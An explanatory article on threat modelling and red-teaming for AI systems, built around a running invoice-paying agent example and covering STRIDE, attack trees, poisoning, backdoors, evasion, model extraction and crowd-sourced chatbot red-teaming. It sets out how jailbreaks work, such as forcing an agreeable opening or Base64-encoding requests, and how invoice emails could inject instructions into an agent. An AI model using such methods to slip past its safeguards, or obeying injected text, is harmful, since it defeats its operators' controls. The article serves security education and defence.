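# Attack surfaces and threat modelling for red-teaming AI systems

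## Threat modelling, attack surfaces and red teams in ordinary software

Red-teaming an AI system means testing it by acting as its attacker, or as a user who runs into its failures, to find weaknesses before others do. Before they start, testers need to decide what needs protecting, who might attack it, what those people know and can do, and which paths they could take. A threat model is a written account of those decisions. The attack surface is the set of all points at which an attacker can put something into a system, take something out or influence what it does. Security engineers developed both ideas before today's AI, for operating systems, mail servers and office programs, and some of their assumptions about software fit AI systems badly.

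### An agent that handles invoices

A company might give its supplier invoices to an AI system. At first the system is just a language model behind a chat window. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that responds to text with text. An employee pastes in an invoice and asks when it is due, and the model answers.

Then the company gives the model tools, which are functions or services that the model can call. The first tool reads the accounts mailbox, and a later one makes payments. The system is now an agent, which means that a language model pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions and reading their results. The agent starts keeping notes on suppliers from one month to the next. It also consults a second agent that checks bank details. (An agent that divides a task and hands the parts to other agents is an orchestrator.) Finally, the company stops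 asking an employee to approve each payment. Each of these steps, however minor it looks, changes what an attacker could gain from the parts already in place.

### Building a threat model

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, a guide for software developers, sets out six stages and starts with assets, the valuable things a system must protect. For the invoice agent, these include the money in the company's account, the suppliers' bank details and the record of who has been paid. Developers then sketch the architecture, showing its subsystems, the data flowing between them and the trust boundaries. A trust boundary is where data or authority passes between parties that are trusted to different degrees. The accounts mailbox is on one, because anyone can send it email and the company acts on what arrives.

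The third stage breaks the application down in more detail. In *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on secure software, advises developers to list the entry points where an attacker could interact with the application and the access rights it will grant to outsiders. They identify and rank threats only after that. Microsoft advises repeating the whole process because nobody finds every threat in one pass and applications keep changing. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good job.

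The second question has no natural stopping point. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that security is a negative requirement. A secure system prevents *all* unauthorised use, and proving that it does would mean showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat.

Checklists help with this, and the best known is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, wrote for Microsoft's own product teams. They first separate three words that people often run together. A threat is something undesirable that could happen, such as a payment going to a thief. A vulnerability is the characteristic of the system that makes it possible, such as a missing check on changed bank details. An attack is what somebody does to exploit the vulnerability. STRIDE then sorts threats into six categories:

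| Category | What happens | One of the 1999 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An attacker passes for a valid user or machine | Forged email |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | Altering data as it crosses a network |
| Repudiation | A user does wrong and nobody can prove it | Deleting files where no log records it |
| Information disclosure | Someone sees data they have no right to see | Reading unencrypted network traffic |
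| Denial of service | The system becomes unavailable or unusable | Crashing a server with a flood of packets |
| Elevation of privilege | An ordinary user gains an administrator's powers | Oversized input that makes a privileged program run the attacker's code |

The memo appeared in an internal Microsoft journal and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, stayed out of public view for more than a decade. STRIDE's categories overlap a good deal. *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, a blog post by a Microsoft engineer, illustrates the overlap with an elevation of privilege that leads to tampering. STRIDE is therefore more useful for thinking of possible threats than for counting them.

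Kohnfelder and Garg also list dangers that software alone cannot fully address. One is an administrator who opens a document from an untrusted source while logged on with full privileges. In 1999 the answer was a policy against doing this. An invoice agent with payment rights can't follow such a policy, because its job is to open documents from untrusted sources.

### Working an attack tree

STRIDE produces a list of threats but doesn't show which path an attacker would choose. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) addresses this by putting the attacker's goal at the root of a tree and the ways of reaching it on the branches. In Schneier's example, a burglar can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or arranging for a faulty installation. These are alternatives, so they hang from an OR node. Eavesdropping on the combination requires both listening in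 and getting the owner to say it aloud, so those hang from an AND node. If each leaf has a cost, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs.

Here is a small tree for the invoice system while an employee still approves payments. The costs are invented.

- **Goal: the company pays money into the attacker's account** (OR: $2,000)
  - Bribe a clerk: $20,000
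  - Break into the link to the bank: $50,000
  - Send a false invoice that gets paid (AND: $2,000)
    - Obtain a real supplier's invoice to copy: $300
    - Set up an email address that resembles the supplier's: $100
    - Get the new bank details past the approver: $1,600

A countermeasure against the cheapest attack can raise the cost of the goal only to that of the next-cheapest attack. Suppose the company now telephones suppliers, on a number it already holds, before it changes any bank details. Getting past the approver might then cost $40,000, which raises the false-invoice branch to $40,400. But the cost of the goal rises only to $20,000, because bribing the clerk is now the cheapest route. In Schneier's safe example, higher pay for the person who knows the combination might raise the price of a bribe from $20,000 to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000,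 presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten that person instead.

The analyst also has to specify the attacker, because different branches of the tree matter for different attackers. Schneier notes that organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, while bored graduate students mostly won't try bribery or blackmail. His tree for PGP, an email encryption program, showed that the length of the encryption key hardly mattered, because recording the victim's keystrokes was much easier than breaking the cipher.

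The numbers are the weak part. Saltzer and Schroeder had already discussed the effort needed to defeat a protection, which they called the work factor. Sometimes it is easy to compute. For example, a computer that tries a million passwords a second can try all 26⁴ = 456,976 four-letter passwords in under half a second. But most protections fail in other ways, for instance when someone finds a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long it will take to find one.

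### Least privilege and the confused deputy

An attacker who takes over a program can usually do whatever that program was allowed to do. This is the argument for least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, which says that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. Least privilege mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also means that fewer privileged programs can interact in unintended ways, and that fewer need examining when someone suspects misuse. Another of the eight principles, separation of privilege, requires two keys held by different parties, so that a single deception is never enough. In the invoice agent's case, the approval of payments by an employee serves as a second key.

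*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates a limit of least privilege with an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

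Every component had followed its rules. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence on its home directory, and it had no way to specify which one it was using for each file. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority for them. Hardy finds that the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could reject the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some users had legitimate reasons to write to that directory. Least privilege would have helped only partly. A licence for the statistics file alone would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have overwritten the statistics.

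Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a token for the debugging file, and the compiler uses its own token for the statistics. A user with no right to write to the billing file has no token for it to give the compiler.

Hardy also notes that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when somebody added the licence. Similarly, the invoice agent's mail reader is fairly harmless until the company adds the payment tool. From then on, the agent has the company's authority to pay while it reads text that suppliers wrote. It is also less able than the compiler to keep that authority separate from the suppliers' text, because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text.

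### Measuring an attack surface

Michael Howard of Microsoft made an early attempt to put a number on attack surfaces. He and two colleagues listed twenty features of Windows that attackers often used, weighted them by expert judgement and compared seven versions of the system. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, wanted a method that developers with little security expertise could apply. They count three kinds of resource:

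- **Methods**, the functions in the program's code. A method that receives data from outside is an entry point, and one that sends data out is an exit point. The route can be indirect: if a login function passes what the user typed to an authentication module, both are entry points.
- **Channels**, such as network connections, through which an attacker reaches the methods.
- **Untrusted data items**, such as files, cookies and database records, which persist between runs and which both the system and an outsider can read or write.

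Each resource *r* then gets a weight, the ratio of its damage potential to the effort an attacker must spend to be able to use it:

der(*r*) = damage potential of *r* / effort to use *r*

For a method, damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with. For a channel it depends on the protocol, and for a data item on the type, since a file can hold executable code and some other items cannot. Effort depends on the access rights an attacker needs first. On an invented scale, a method that runs with full administrator powers (5) and is open to anybody (1) contributes 5, while a method with ordinary powers (3) that only administrators can reach (5) contributes 0.6. The measurement consists of three separate totals, over the methods *M*, the channels *C* and the data items *I*:

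⟨ Σ der(*m*), Σ der(*c*), Σ der(*d*) ⟩, for *m* in *M*, *c* in *C* and *d* in *I*

Manadhata and Wing prove that adding one or more resources to a system's attack surface, with everything else unchanged, preserves every existing potential attack and makes new ones possible. A "potential attack" is any run of the system that includes an input or an output, so the theorem compares opportunities for attack, not the number of actual flaws in the code. Since nobody can predict those flaws, they assume that every method has one. Their tests on real software are modest but encouraging. ProFTPD, a file server designed to be more secure than the older Wu-FTPD, had a smaller attack surface when measured by methods, and most of the security patches they examined in open-source programs reduced the measured attack surface.

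The metric leaves out the attacker's skill and resources, which an attack tree requires. It can also produce odd results. Manadhata and Wing compare a system with 1,000 entry points of weight 1 and a system with a single entry point of weight 999. The first has the larger attack surface, yet intuitively it is safer. They reply that the metric is only for comparing similar systems, where such extremes should not arise. They do arise with the invoice agent, because the payment tool adds only one item to the count but makes the mailbox much more dangerous.

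More fundamentally, the formal model assumes that engineers can specify how software behaves. It treats every method as an action with a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. Engineers can therefore trace where outside data goes and which methods it can reach. No one can write a useful postcondition for a language model, because it may respond to an email with a summary or with a call to any tool it has. A cautious engineer would therefore treat every one of those tools as an entry point once a stranger's email reaches the model.

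### Red teams, penetration tests and benchmarks

The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the practice to computers in the 1980s, with teams that played the attacker against classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired similar "tiger teams". After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the work expanded to include testing the security of buildings and trying to deceive staff.

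That breadth is the main difference from a penetration test, in which testers look for exploitable flaws in an agreed set of systems. A red team plays a particular adversary with a particular goal and uses any route that leads there, such as a phishing email or an unlocked door. It often also tests whether the defenders notice. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats emulating an adversary as the defining feature of red teaming, which the team does under formal rules of engagement. Majumdar and colleagues think this is too narrow and want red teams to challenge a project's assumptions from its inception, including whether it needs AI at all. Besides trying to steal from the company through its invoice agent, such a team would have asked much earlier whether an agent should pay invoices without approval, a question that an attack on the finished product can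 easily miss.

A benchmark gives every system the same fixed tasks and scores them by the same rule, so results are easy to compare. But a good score shows only that the system handled those inputs. A red team changes its approach whenever an attempt fails, as a real attacker would, which makes its results harder to compare.

Ordinary security testing and AI red teaming have so far overlapped little. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers about conventional red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the conventional teams had exploited an AI component. All of the AI teams had, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or analysing it for vulnerabilities.

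## The model as a target, 2004 to 2021

Researchers first treated trained models as targets when they studied spam filters. A spam filter is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A training algorithm derives its rules from emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, and spammers wrote many of those emails. In 2004, two research groups showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear classifier, which adds up a weighted score for each word. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts this work among the earliest of its kind.

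Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, then sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes. Their own example was a system that detects intrusions in network traffic, but the scheme fits spam just as well:

| Axis | One end | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker supplies some of the training data and so changes the model | Exploratory: the attacker leaves training alone and probes the finished model |
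| Specificity | Targeted: the attack concerns one email or a small group | Indiscriminate: any email of a broad class will do |
| Security violation | Integrity: spam reaches the inbox | Availability: the filter makes so many errors that it becomes useless |

A spammer who rewords an advertisement until it gets through the filter is mounting an exploratory integrity attack. The table also had categories for attacks that few people had considered, such as ruining a filter by sending it spam to learn from.

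### Poisoning and backdoors

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, carried out that attack in 2008 on SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word *w* a raw spam score:

P(*w*) = *s* / (*s* + *h*)

Here *s* is the share of the spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and *h* is the share of the legitimate emails that do. Suppose a company has trained the filter on 5,000 emails of each kind, and a certain supplier's name appears in 20 legitimate emails and no spam. The name's score is 0. A rival who wants the company to miss that supplier's next bid sends 101 junk emails containing the name. The company correctly labels them as spam and trains the filter on them. This raises *s* to 101/5,101 = 0.0198, while *h* stays at 20/5,000 = 0.004, so the score rises to 0.0198 / (0.0198 + 0.004) = 0.83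 and the filter treats the supplier's name as a sign of spam.

Nelson and colleagues tested this targeted attack on 20 emails. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. Their indiscriminate version put an entire English dictionary into each message. When 1% of the training emails came from the attacker, the filter misclassified so much legitimate email that most users would have been better off without it. The messages were conspicuous, though, because when they made up 2% of the training emails, they contained more than six times as many words as the original training set.

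Researchers now use the term poisoning for attacks on training. An attacker who controls the labels can mislabel some examples. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can't change the labels but makes small changes to the examples so that the trained model gets a particular later input wrong. Either way, the attacker needs some influence over training, which is hard to get in practice. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list all involve models that kept learning after release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016 and stayed online for less than a day, and attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Barreno and colleagues had warned that continuous training lets an attacker shape a model gradually, which may be hard to notice.

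A backdoor is a form of poisoning that has no visible effect until the attacker uses it. In the first such attack, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed the labels on those images to a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. A model that checks invoices could similarly learn to approve any invoice with a particular mark in the corner. The attacker has to control some of the training data and, later, the input that carries the mark. Indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up as a drop in accuracy, but a model with a backdoor can easily pass an accuracy test because the testers don't know which mark to try.

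### Evasion

In an evasion attack the model stays as it is and the attacker changes the input. The altered input is an adversarial example, and in images the change is often too small for a person to see. In 2013, two groups independently found such examples by treating the search as an optimisation problem, and one of them showed that deep neural networks were vulnerable. A common way to write the problem is:

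maximise L(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the original input, *y* its correct label and δ the change to the input. The loss L measures how wrong the output of the model *f* is, and ε limits the size of δ, which the example below measures as the largest change to any single feature.

Suppose the company has a small model that flags false invoices. It rates three features from 0 to 1, multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and flags the invoice if the total is above zero. The numbers are invented.

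| Feature | Weight | False invoice | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the supplier's usual amount | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Similarity to the supplier's usual layout | −3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Urgency of the wording | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Constant | | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| **Score** | | **0.3 (flagged)** | **−0.3 (passed)** |

With ε = 0.1, the attacker may move each feature by up to 0.1. The gradient of the loss gives the slope in each feature, which shows which way to move it to make the model more wrong. Moving every feature the full distance lowers the score by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6, enough to get the invoice through. The loss, here ln(1 + e^−score), rises from 0.55 to 0.85. This single step, δ = ε · sign(∇L), is called the fast gradient sign method, and for a linear model it finds the best possible attack. In a neural network the slope varies with the input, so attackers use projected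 gradient descent, which takes many small steps and pulls the input back inside the limit after each one.

Invisible changes to an image can have large effects, perhaps because many tiny shifts in the score add up. If a linear model has weights of average size 0.05, changing every pixel of a 10,000-pixel image by 0.001 can shift the score by 0.5.

An attacker who can't see the gradient can estimate it by changing the input slightly and watching the score. Some methods need only a yes or no from the model, and recent ones typically take fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that and try the result on the real target, which often works because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Researchers have also used physical objects for evasion, including printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition and stickers that made a classifier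 misread road signs. In security applications, the altered input must still function. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) notes that gradients can still guide such an attack, provided the attacker can build a real file with the features specified by the calculation.

### Extraction and membership inference

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by querying it. The invoice model contains four unknown numbers, so an outsider who can submit feature values and see the scores can recover them with four queries. An input of all zeros returns the constant, −0.8. Setting the first feature to 1 and the others to 0 returns 1.2, so the first weight is 2, and two more queries give the other two weights. Neural networks are far harder to copy, and attackers usually settle for a model that performs about as well as the original. They often want the copy so that they can compute gradients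 on it and use the results to attack the original.

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Training reduces a model's loss on the examples it learns from, so their loss tends to be lower than that of new examples. The simplest attack computes the loss on the record and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. If the model was trained on a study of patients with a rare disease, a correct "member" guess reveals a diagnosis. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single record, limits the attack's success but usually reduces the model's accuracy. It doesn't guarantee protection against model extraction, because it protects only the training data.

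Barreno and colleagues' table has no column for either attack. The model keeps giving correct and timely answers while it leaks information, so neither attack compromises integrity or availability.

### Describing the attacker

Evasion is easy for someone who has the model's weights and much harder for someone who sees only the word "rejected". Researchers therefore describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal is to violate integrity, availability or privacy. For knowledge, they use three terms:

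- **White box:** the attacker knows everything, including the model's design, its weights and its training data.
- **Black box:** the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but can often send it queries.
- **Grey box:** the attacker knows something in between, such as the design but not the weights.

Capability is what the attacker can do, such as altering training data, labels, inputs or source code. An attacker who knows every weight of an invoice-processing model may still have no way to submit an invoice to it.

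A claim of robustness is meaningless without this description. The model above will flag the false invoice after any change smaller than 0.05 per feature, because 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, which is its margin. This proof gives no guarantee against an attacker who can change each feature by 0.1. Many published defences failed for a similar reason, because their inventors had tested them only against weak attackers. Some defences hid the gradient and failed once attackers learned to approximate it. In one study, researchers bypassed 13 defences with adaptive attacks, which they tailored to each defence.

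Researchers use the labels "white-box" and "gray-box" inconsistently. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues found one paper that called an attacker "white-box" and another that called much the same attacker "gray-box". Both attackers knew the model but not its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues would replace the labels with a statement of whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component of the system.

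### Gradients and real attackers

Their larger complaint is that research has concentrated on attacks that criminals seldom use. To check, they examined a commercial phishing detector that judges web pages by their appearance. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and was unsure about 9,174 that imitated the 40 most commonly targeted sites. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that could conceivably be adversarial examples. Of the 100, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 used cropping and 16 left the name out. None of these techniques requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades.

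The evidence is suggestive but limited. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove how a given page was made. Their sample also includes only pages the detector classified with low confidence, so it would exclude any attack good enough to get a confident "safe" rating.

Their argument about effort is stronger. Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed entrant 608. But the winning team had two people and finished on day 42, partly because they were waiting to see what their rivals did, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. Real attackers also face more than one model. Facebook's defences against spam have four layers, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which one caught them. As in Schneier's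 attack trees, a sensible attacker looks for the route that takes the least effort, which is rarely to optimise against a single model.

Other papers reach similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It cautions that academics staged some of them without malice or an obvious criminal use. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detectors, whose gradients outsiders can't see and which aren't designed for outsiders to query.

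Defenders of worst-case tests usually reply that the tests still bound the risk. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* concedes that attackers will rarely know the training data, but justifies assuming that they do as a worst-case analysis. If no change within the limit can fool a model, it doesn't matter how the attacker chooses the change. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but object to companies paying for defences against unlikely attacks before likely ones.

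The reply is correct but covers less than it seems to. A failed white-box attack is evidence but not proof that no successful change exists, and proofs take a lot of computation for large networks. More importantly, any bound applies only to changes within the chosen limit. Robustness to small changes gives no assurance against a large one, such as a phisher deleting the logo. So a red team needs to try crude tricks even on a model that has passed sophisticated tests.

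### What remains in the NIST taxonomy

All five classes of attack are still in the current edition of the NIST taxonomy, from March 2025. For predictive AI, which includes classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks mainly by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy. This is Barreno and colleagues' third axis with privacy added.

The edition carries poisoning, backdoors, membership inference and extraction over to generative AI, which produces text or images. Poisoning may have become easier, because developers collect training data from all over the web. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content. The edition has no separate entry for evasion of generative systems, and it puts most attacks through the input under prompt injection, the use of text to override a system's instructions.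 It also adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse, which is getting the system to produce something its owner has tried to prevent.

The taxonomy has only a short section on agents, which describes research on their security as at an early stage. Agents are vulnerable to the same attacks as generative models, but because they can use tools, a successful attack may make them run the attacker's code or send out private data. The most important addition for agents is an attacker capability that the taxonomy calls resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that a model will read while it works. Every supplier who emails an invoice to the company has this capability, without knowing anything about the model or querying it.

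## Testing chat models, and the case for testing their use in society, 2022 to 2025

A chat model's mistakes are harder to count than a spam filter's, because most of the open-ended text it writes has no label to check it against. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic instead tried to make their models say something harmful, then had a person or another model judge the reply. They called this red teaming, and the term spread. A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, used it eight times, and the first flaw listed in its definition was "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

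### Programs and crowdworkers as attackers

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one model to attack another. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text classified the chatbot's answers. Given only the start of a list of questions to ask someone, Gopher wrote half a million questions. The classifier marked 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

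The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacking model whenever the chatbot's answer was offensive. This pushed the rate of offensive answers above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well. A high success rate may therefore mean that a red team has repeatedly found the same weakness. Penalising the attacking model for straying too far from the original style of question kept more variety. With a somewhat heavier penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human adversaries.

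The count also depends on the classifier's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, those errors would account for nearly 5,000 of the 18,444. Perez and colleagues suggest having people or other classifiers check the flagged cases, but this would not catch the harmful answers that the classifier misses.

Anthropic used people. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to "behave badly" on topics of their own choosing. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The assistant ran on models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, and of four types:

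- **Plain:** a language model with one example conversation to make it behave like an assistant.
- **Prompted:** the same model with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- **Rejection sampling:** the prompted model writes 16 replies, and a second model, trained on the workers' choices, selects the two least harmful.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback:** further training changes the prompted model itself, so that it writes replies the second model scores highly.

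The models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, though often because their replies were evasive. The models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as their size increased, while the other types showed no clear trend. The 14 examples made little difference, which surprised the researchers because the same examples had worked well in earlier tests with a fixed set of prompts.

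The attacks were less varied than their number suggests. About 50 workers produced 80% of them, and some workers, who were paid by the task, reused a template and changed a word or two. Nobody tried to get harmful code, although the training data included Python. The attacks were also hard to score. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the rating to a yes or no raised agreement only to 0.49.

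### The contest at DEF CON

In August 2023, DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas, opened the same kind of test to the public. Eight developers supplied models. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 participants held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. They chose from 21 challenges and submitted 6,384 conversations they thought had succeeded. Graders accepted 2,702 of these.

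They didn't spread their effort according to how serious the harms were. The most popular challenge, extracting a hidden credit card number, drew 2,350 conversations, while getting a model to give false information about citizens' rights drew 275. Grading also had the same problem that Ganguli and colleagues had met. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one of the organisers recalls a trial event at Howard University where he couldn't grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. He concluded that final grades needed more than one person.

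### Why safety training leaves gaps

Many of these attacks were jailbreaks, inputs with which a user gets a model to break the rules it was trained or told to follow. A jailbreak draws out something the model can already do, whereas an adversarial example used against a classifier causes an error. People can usually read a jailbreak, and one that works for one request often works for others.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two gaps in training. One of these is what the paper calls competing objectives. A chat model first learns to predict text from a large collection, then is trained to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and these aims can conflict. For example, an attacker can add an instruction to begin the reply with a cheerful agreement. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless. A refusal is very unlikely after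 such an opening, so the model goes on to give the forbidden answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreement with "Hello!", GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers, which suggests that the attack depended on the agreement.

The other gap is mismatched generalisation. Safety training uses much less data than the first stage of training, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training never covers. GPT-4 could read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, presumably because its training data contained plenty of it. Its training probably included no refusals of encoded requests, and it answered some that it would have refused in plain English.

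Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the requests tested, including all 32 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming sets. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, accurate or not, and the models date from spring 2023. Their explanation has held up better than these figures. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports the second part of it with attacks that combine several techniques, though *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the whole account as a hypothesis. If the explanation is right, making models larger won't fix either problem, because the conflict between objectives remains and a more capable model may have more abilities that safety training has missed.

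### The objection that this tests the wrong thing

At this stage, the company's invoice system is still only a chat window. A jailbreak that makes it insult a supplier would be embarrassing, but a believable wrong answer about a supplier's bank details could cost the company a lot of money, and a user could get one without breaking any rules.

Majumdar and colleagues therefore separate red teaming of the model from red teaming of the whole system over its life, which they divide into inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the design stage, a red team might ask whether employees will come to depend on the assistant's answers. During maintenance, it would check whether staff have had so many false warnings that they ignore the real ones. At retirement, it would find out who still holds copies of the pasted invoices. Majumdar and colleagues want flaws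 in the model to prompt a new look at the organisation, and knowledge of how people work to determine what is tested in the model.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied six public exercises, including Anthropic's and the one at DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three published examples of the harmful outputs, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether anyone had fixed the problems. They conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

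The evidence supports a milder criticism than the phrase suggests. It can be reasonable to release a model after finding flaws if the developer fixes the serious ones first, and Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may do more in private than they disclose. Every exercise also found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. But a customer deciding whether to trust the invoice assistant learns very little from being told that a red team has tested it.

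Red teaming also requires someone to decide what counts as harmful. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, compare red teaming with content moderation, the work of removing harmful posts from social media. Platforms that first relied on their own employees often underestimated the harms faced by women and by racial and sexual minorities. AI companies could easily repeat this mistake. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, but most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms.

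Working conditions also affect the results. Employees have job security but may be unable to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about what they find. Crowdworkers have fewer protections and, as in Anthropic's exercise, reasons to hurry. The work may also harm the people who do it, since some content moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder and red teamers have to imagine abuse as well as read it. Gillespie and colleagues argue this mainly by analogy, and the little direct evidence is mixed. Ganguli and colleagues found that their workers generally enjoyed the task. Nobody at DEF CON asked for the therapist on call, but Gillespie and colleagues think people may just have been reluctant to ask.

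### Three weaknesses outside the model

A socio-technical vulnerability is a weakness in how people and institutions use a system, or in how it affects them, that can lead to harm even when the model and software work as intended. Many of these weaknesses are quite easy to test, though they can sound vague.

One risk is that people rely too much on an answer that looks correct. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a false statement by its customer service chatbot. In the invoice case, an employee might pay a false invoice because the assistant labelled it as normal. To test for this, the company could give 40 employees realistic batches of invoices that include some false ones. Half would work alone, and half would use an assistant that the testers had set to label the false invoices as normal. Suppose each group saw 100 false invoices, and the first group caught 80 while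 the second caught 55. Over-reliance would then have lowered the detection rate by 25 percentage points. Testers who only questioned the model could find wrong answers, but not which ones an employee would believe.

Other harms fall on people outside the conversation. Perez and colleagues found that their chatbot gave out real people's and hospitals' phone numbers as its own contact details. The user may be satisfied with such a reply, but the hospital gets the calls. Testers can ask a model for contact details in many ways, extract every number from its replies and check who owns it. With the invoice assistant, the person harmed is more likely to be an honest supplier paid late because of a false warning. The company could run a year of genuine invoices through the assistant and compare the rates of false warnings for small and large suppliers. It could then ask the suppliers what a month's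 delay would cost them.

That supplier may complain to an inbox that nobody reads. Gillespie and colleagues point out that ChatGPT users can mark an answer as bad and choose a reason, but it isn't clear how this feedback reaches the designers. Testing a reporting channel costs almost nothing. A tester reports a known fault through the public channel, without revealing that it is a test, and records whether anyone replies and how long the report takes to reach somebody who can fix the fault. A month later, the tester checks whether the fault remains. Majumdar and colleagues propose standard report forms and coordination centres that would pass each report to every developer it concerns.

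### Starting from losses

A red team can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis, to find cases like these more systematically than by thinking of them one at a time. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed STPA. Majumdar and colleagues draw on systems theory and cite her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Analysts using STPA start from the losses that nobody is willing to accept and work out how faulty control could allow them, whereas older methods usually start with which component could fail and what would follow.

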